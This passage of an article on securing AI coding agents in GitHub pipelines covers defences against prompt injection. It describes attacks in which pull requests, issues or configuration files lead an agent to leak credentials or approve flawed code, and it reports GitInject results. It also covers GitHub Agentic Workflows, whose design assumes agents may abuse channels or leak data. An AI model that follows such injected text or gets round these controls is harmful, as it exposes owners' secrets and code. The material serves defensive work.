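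Requiring approval only for changes to pipeline files would also save a lot of clicking, but it would miss indirect poisoning.

Approval also works better when the approver has something easy to judge. Few people can reliably tell whether 400 lines of code are safe, but a maintainer can easily say whether they meant to publish a release. npm's staged publishing, which GitHub introduced in May 2026, relies on something close to this easier judgement. A new version waits until a maintainer approves it with a second authentication factor, so a publishing key alone is not enough to release it. Three months before this option existed, someone used a stolen key to publish the unauthorised Cline release in the middle of the night. With it, a maintainer could have rejected the release without reading any code. However, staged publishing is optional, and it helps much less if the harmful change is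 inside a release that the maintainer was expecting.

### Limiting what can influence a run

A repository owner can require particular reviewers to approve any change to the workflow folder. This blocks direct poisoning of the main branch and adds little review work, because agents seldom edit workflow files. It doesn't protect the scripts, tests and settings that the workflows load, or workflow files on unmerged side branches.

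Workflows also run other people's actions. In October 2026 GitHub introduced *lockfiles*, which record the exact commit of every action a workflow uses, including actions called by other actions. The workflow keeps running the recorded commit even if someone moves the version tag, so lockfiles would have protected workflows that had them before the tj-actions and Trivy attacks. GitHub (2026) warns that locking doesn't show that the recorded code is safe. The lockfile is in the workflow folder, so the same review rule can protect it.

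**Agent configuration files.** A reviewing agent should load its instructions from the trusted branch, not from the change under review, so that a contributor can't rewrite them. The drawback is that developers can't try out new instructions before merging them, which is why Copilot's code review reads them from the branch under review. The agent may still read the proposed file as part of the change, but it then receives the file as material to review, not as instructions from the owner.

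Deleting suspicious files from the checkout is a cruder alternative. Isbarov and colleagues tested this with Markdown files and warn that the list of files to delete keeps growing. The Gemini tool also loads commands from TOML files, and Claude Code Action supports custom tools written in Python and TypeScript. The researchers didn't test whether attackers could use these, but a Markdown filter would miss them. Agent vendors decide which files count as instructions, and any update can add another.

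**Outputs.** When a later step uses an agent's answer, the script should accept only values from a fixed list. The benefit doesn't depend on how the model behaves. If there are k permitted answers, someone who controls the model completely still conveys at most

log₂ k

bits of information per run. With five labels, that is about 2.3 bits, which is far too little to contain a command. The limit says nothing about how important the choice is, however. "Approve" or "reject" is a single bit, and it may be enough to get code merged. The list also can't include answers that nobody foresaw, so this defence suits labels much better than summaries or code.

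**Shared files.** Release jobs should not load a cache, even though builds are slower without one. Cline's release jobs no longer load one. GitHub's read-only rule for runs that outsiders can trigger also has a small drawback. GitHub says these runs can no longer save files to the default branch's cache, so owners who want faster builds need a separate workflow, started by a trusted event, to fill it. Neither measure covers artifacts, so a release job must still avoid executing files that a less trusted run produced.

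### Why a warning in the prompt isn't a boundary

Many owners add a line to the prompt telling the agent to ignore instructions in issues or pull requests. This may reduce successful attacks, but it can't limit what an attacker can do, because the model processes the warning the same way it processes the attack. A read-only token does limit the attacker, because any write attempted with it is rejected even if the attack has manipulated the agent.

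The difference matters most when attempts are cheap. If each malicious issue succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n issues succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each malicious issue has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63% after 100 issues and 95% after 300. These figures treat attempts as independent, which real ones aren't. Almost every test in GitInject gave the same result each time, so repeating a failed attack unchanged would often fail again. But an attacker can change the wording, and the owner can't test every wording in advance.

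A second model that screens text for attacks has the same weakness, since it also has to read the attacker's words.

### Limiting what a run is allowed to do

A read-only job token stops an agent from pushing code, editing issues or moving tags with that token. It doesn't protect the run's other credentials or the shared cache. If one step needs to write, the workflow's owner can put it in a separate job and give only that job write permission.

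Short-lived credentials address what happens after a theft. GitHub added support for *OpenID Connect*, a standard way for one service to vouch for an identity to another, in 2021. It works roughly as follows:

1. The job asks GitHub for a signed statement of where it is running, including the repository and branch.
2. The job sends the statement to the cloud provider or package index.
3. The provider checks the signature and compares the details with rules that the owner set in advance.
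4. If they match, the provider issues a credential that soon expires.

The repository therefore has no permanent cloud key for a run to leak. GitHub calls removing long-lived credentials from pipelines the "number one thing you can do" against these attacks. For example, someone used Cline's npm token eight days after Khan published his findings. A credential that lasted an hour would have expired by then.

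A credential's expiry doesn't help if the attacker's code runs inside the trusted job, because that code can also request a credential and use it at once. In the attack Depi described on Codex's release pipeline, the last step was to reach the identity that npm trusted. The owner's rules also need to be narrow, because if the provider accepts any branch of the repository, an agent may be able to get the production credential from its own branch.

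Protected environments deal with that case for stored secrets. The owner puts the production keys in an environment that only the main branch can use, and can also require a reviewer's approval. A workflow on the agent's branch then can't read the keys, even if the agent wrote the workflow. For those keys, this closes the route Khan found in Copilot. Once somebody merges the agent's code, though, the keys' safety again depends on the review.

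In March 2026, GitHub (2026) announced plans to let owners tie a secret to a particular workflow file, so that a modified or unexpected workflow wouldn't receive it. It also planned to change write access so that it no longer included the right to manage secrets. GitHub aimed to release both changes within about six months, but neither was in the list of shipped changes it published in July. Tying a secret to a workflow would help against new workflow files, but presumably not against a changed script that the approved workflow calls.

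Test and production releases also need separate identities, which Cline's lacked. Separating them would have required a different publisher account for the editor extension and a different package name for the nightly command-line tool. Users would have had the inconvenience of installing something else to try a nightly version, but an attacker with a stolen nightly key could have reached only those who had chosen to run test software.

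Owners can also try to keep stolen credentials from leaving the runner. GitHub's March plans included a firewall outside the runner's virtual machine, where code on the runner couldn't switch it off even with administrator rights. By July a technical preview could record outgoing connections but not yet block them. Blocking would make theft harder, but it wouldn't stop an agent from posting a key in a GitHub comment, because the run normally needs access to GitHub.

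In October, GitHub (2026) released a preview of a different firewall, which inspects packages before a runner or coding agent downloads them. One of its checks looks for releases with weaker proof of origin than earlier ones, a flaw the unauthorised Cline release had. Only GitHub Enterprise Cloud customers can use the preview.

### What GitInject measured

Isbarov and colleagues tested several defences against the nine GitInject attacks that arrive through a pull request. They also tested how each defence affected the agents' performance on five ordinary review tasks.

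| Defence | Attacks that still worked | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Don't store the job token at checkout | 6 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Remove Markdown files from the checkout | 3 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 9 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Exclude outside authors | 0 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Recommended combination: no stored token, restricted tools, no Markdown files | 2 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
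| Recommended combination, and exclude outside authors | 0 of 9 | 3 of 5 |

Not storing the job token is the easiest choice in the table. It takes one line in the workflow file (`persist-credentials: false`) and stopped three attacks without breaking any of the five tasks. Isbarov and colleagues recommend it for every repository that uses the checkout action, with or without an agent. It would break a later step that pushes with the stored token, but none of the tasks had one. It doesn't protect other credentials, so the attack on Google's API key still succeeded.

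Restricting the agent's tools also stopped that attack by removing the commands it relied on, but the agent could no longer do the one ordinary task that needed a shell. The restriction made no difference to the four attacks on the reviewer's judgment, because those attacks can make a reviewer overlook a flaw without running any commands.

The recommended combination of defences did well against credential theft, but two attacks that didn't steal credentials still worked. One used a pull request description to persuade the reviewer to overlook a flaw, and the other ran up the owner's bill.

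The "advise but not merge" result understates the restriction's benefit. Isbarov and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it achieved its original aim, such as a misleading review or a stolen token, and attackers could still make the agent do these things. The restriction prevents automatic merges, but the count doesn't reflect that. Its value depends on the judgement of the person who decides whether to merge, and that person may be relying on the misleading review.

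Excluding outside authors stopped all nine attacks because all nine came from outside authors. The filter kept the agent from starting, so it would have stopped any more attacks of the same kind. Isbarov and colleagues acknowledge this and add that a malicious configuration file would get past the filter if somebody had already merged it. An attack from a colleague's stolen account would too.

The filter alone and the filter combined with all the other defences both stopped all nine attacks, and the filter alone completed one more task. The other defences aren't necessarily redundant, because the test included no attacks from trusted authors, which are the attacks an owner would want them for.

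If an agent that can already push to the repository works under an account on the trusted list, the filter lets its pull requests through, so the relevant result is 2 of 9, not zero. The experiment also left out the two attacks that arrive through an issue, because none of these defences covers that route. The results therefore don't show how well a triage agent like Cline's would hold up. They also don't cover poisoned caches or scripts that act on an agent's answer, and with only five ordinary tasks, they give just a rough idea of how the defences affect ordinary work.

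### How GitHub Agentic Workflows puts these together

GitHub Agentic Workflows builds many of these defences into one system. Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* that GitHub made it generally available on 28 October 2026, on free and paid plans. An owner writes a plain English description of a task in a Markdown file, and a compiler turns the file into a standard workflow.

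The designers distrust the agent more than Goel does. According to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), they assume that it will try to read and write things it shouldn't, communicate through unintended channels and abuse the channels it is allowed to use. A run goes roughly like this:

1. The agent starts in an isolated container with no secrets and limited internet access. A separate proxy holds the key for the language model and passes the agent's requests on. Another component holds the credentials for its other tools.
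2. The agent can read from GitHub but can't change anything there. If it wants to post a comment or open a pull request, it submits a request, which the system stores.
3. After the agent has finished, fixed rules check the requests. The owner decides which kinds of change the agent may ask for and how many, such as at most three pull requests per run. The checks also remove secrets and unwanted content such as links.
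4. A separate job looks for signs of prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code, as GitHub's *Threat Detection* explains.
5. Only then does a job with write permission make the changes.

Keeping the model's key out of the container is an improvement on the actions described earlier, where the agent's own software held it. The fixed rules matter more than the detection job, which GitHub describes as AI-powered, so it can't guarantee anything.

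Agentic Workflows protects best against agents that misuse their own credentials and scripts that act on free-form answers. It protects less against the code an agent submits. If the owner lets the agent open pull requests, the code in them can later run in the project's ordinary pipeline with that pipeline's permissions. The agent's effective authority therefore still depends on workflows that Agentic Workflows doesn't manage.

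It also can't easily detect when permitted text contains information that should stay private, as GitLost showed. In March GitHub said it would add controls based on whether a repository is public or private and on the role of the person who wrote the text. Such a control could have stopped the GitLost leak if it had covered the agent's comments.

GitHub's *Security Best Practices* says that workflows triggered by a pull request ignore forks by default, so outside contributors get no automatic help unless the owner allows it. GitHub also acknowledges a trade-off between keeping secrets from the agent and letting it do useful work, because coding tasks need compilers, scripts and access to the project's files. To keep the agent useful, GitHub lets it use but not change many of the runner's files. GitHub describes the design in detail but doesn't report how often attacks get through it.

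### Who gets the protection

GitHub applied several of the 2026 changes automatically, including the read-only cache and the hold on suspicious runs. It also made Dependabot wait three days before proposing a new release, except for security fixes. The unauthorised Cline release was available for about eight hours, so a project that updated only through Dependabot would not have received it.

Owners have to turn on many of the stronger protections themselves. GitHub (2026) lets administrators require lockfiles but doesn't do so by default, and somebody also has to set up execution protections and staged publishing. Houwing writes that many of the new protections are optional for existing organisations and that some break existing workflows.

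LeMagIT's *GitHub décline son arsenal pour limiter les attaques de type « Pwn Request »* (2026) argues that GitHub's strategy will work only if the whole ecosystem adopts the tools. That claim may be too strong, because a release job without a shared cache is safer whatever other projects do. But the Trivy attackers reached other companies' credentials through a scanner those companies trusted, and a repository owner can't turn on protections in another project's repository.
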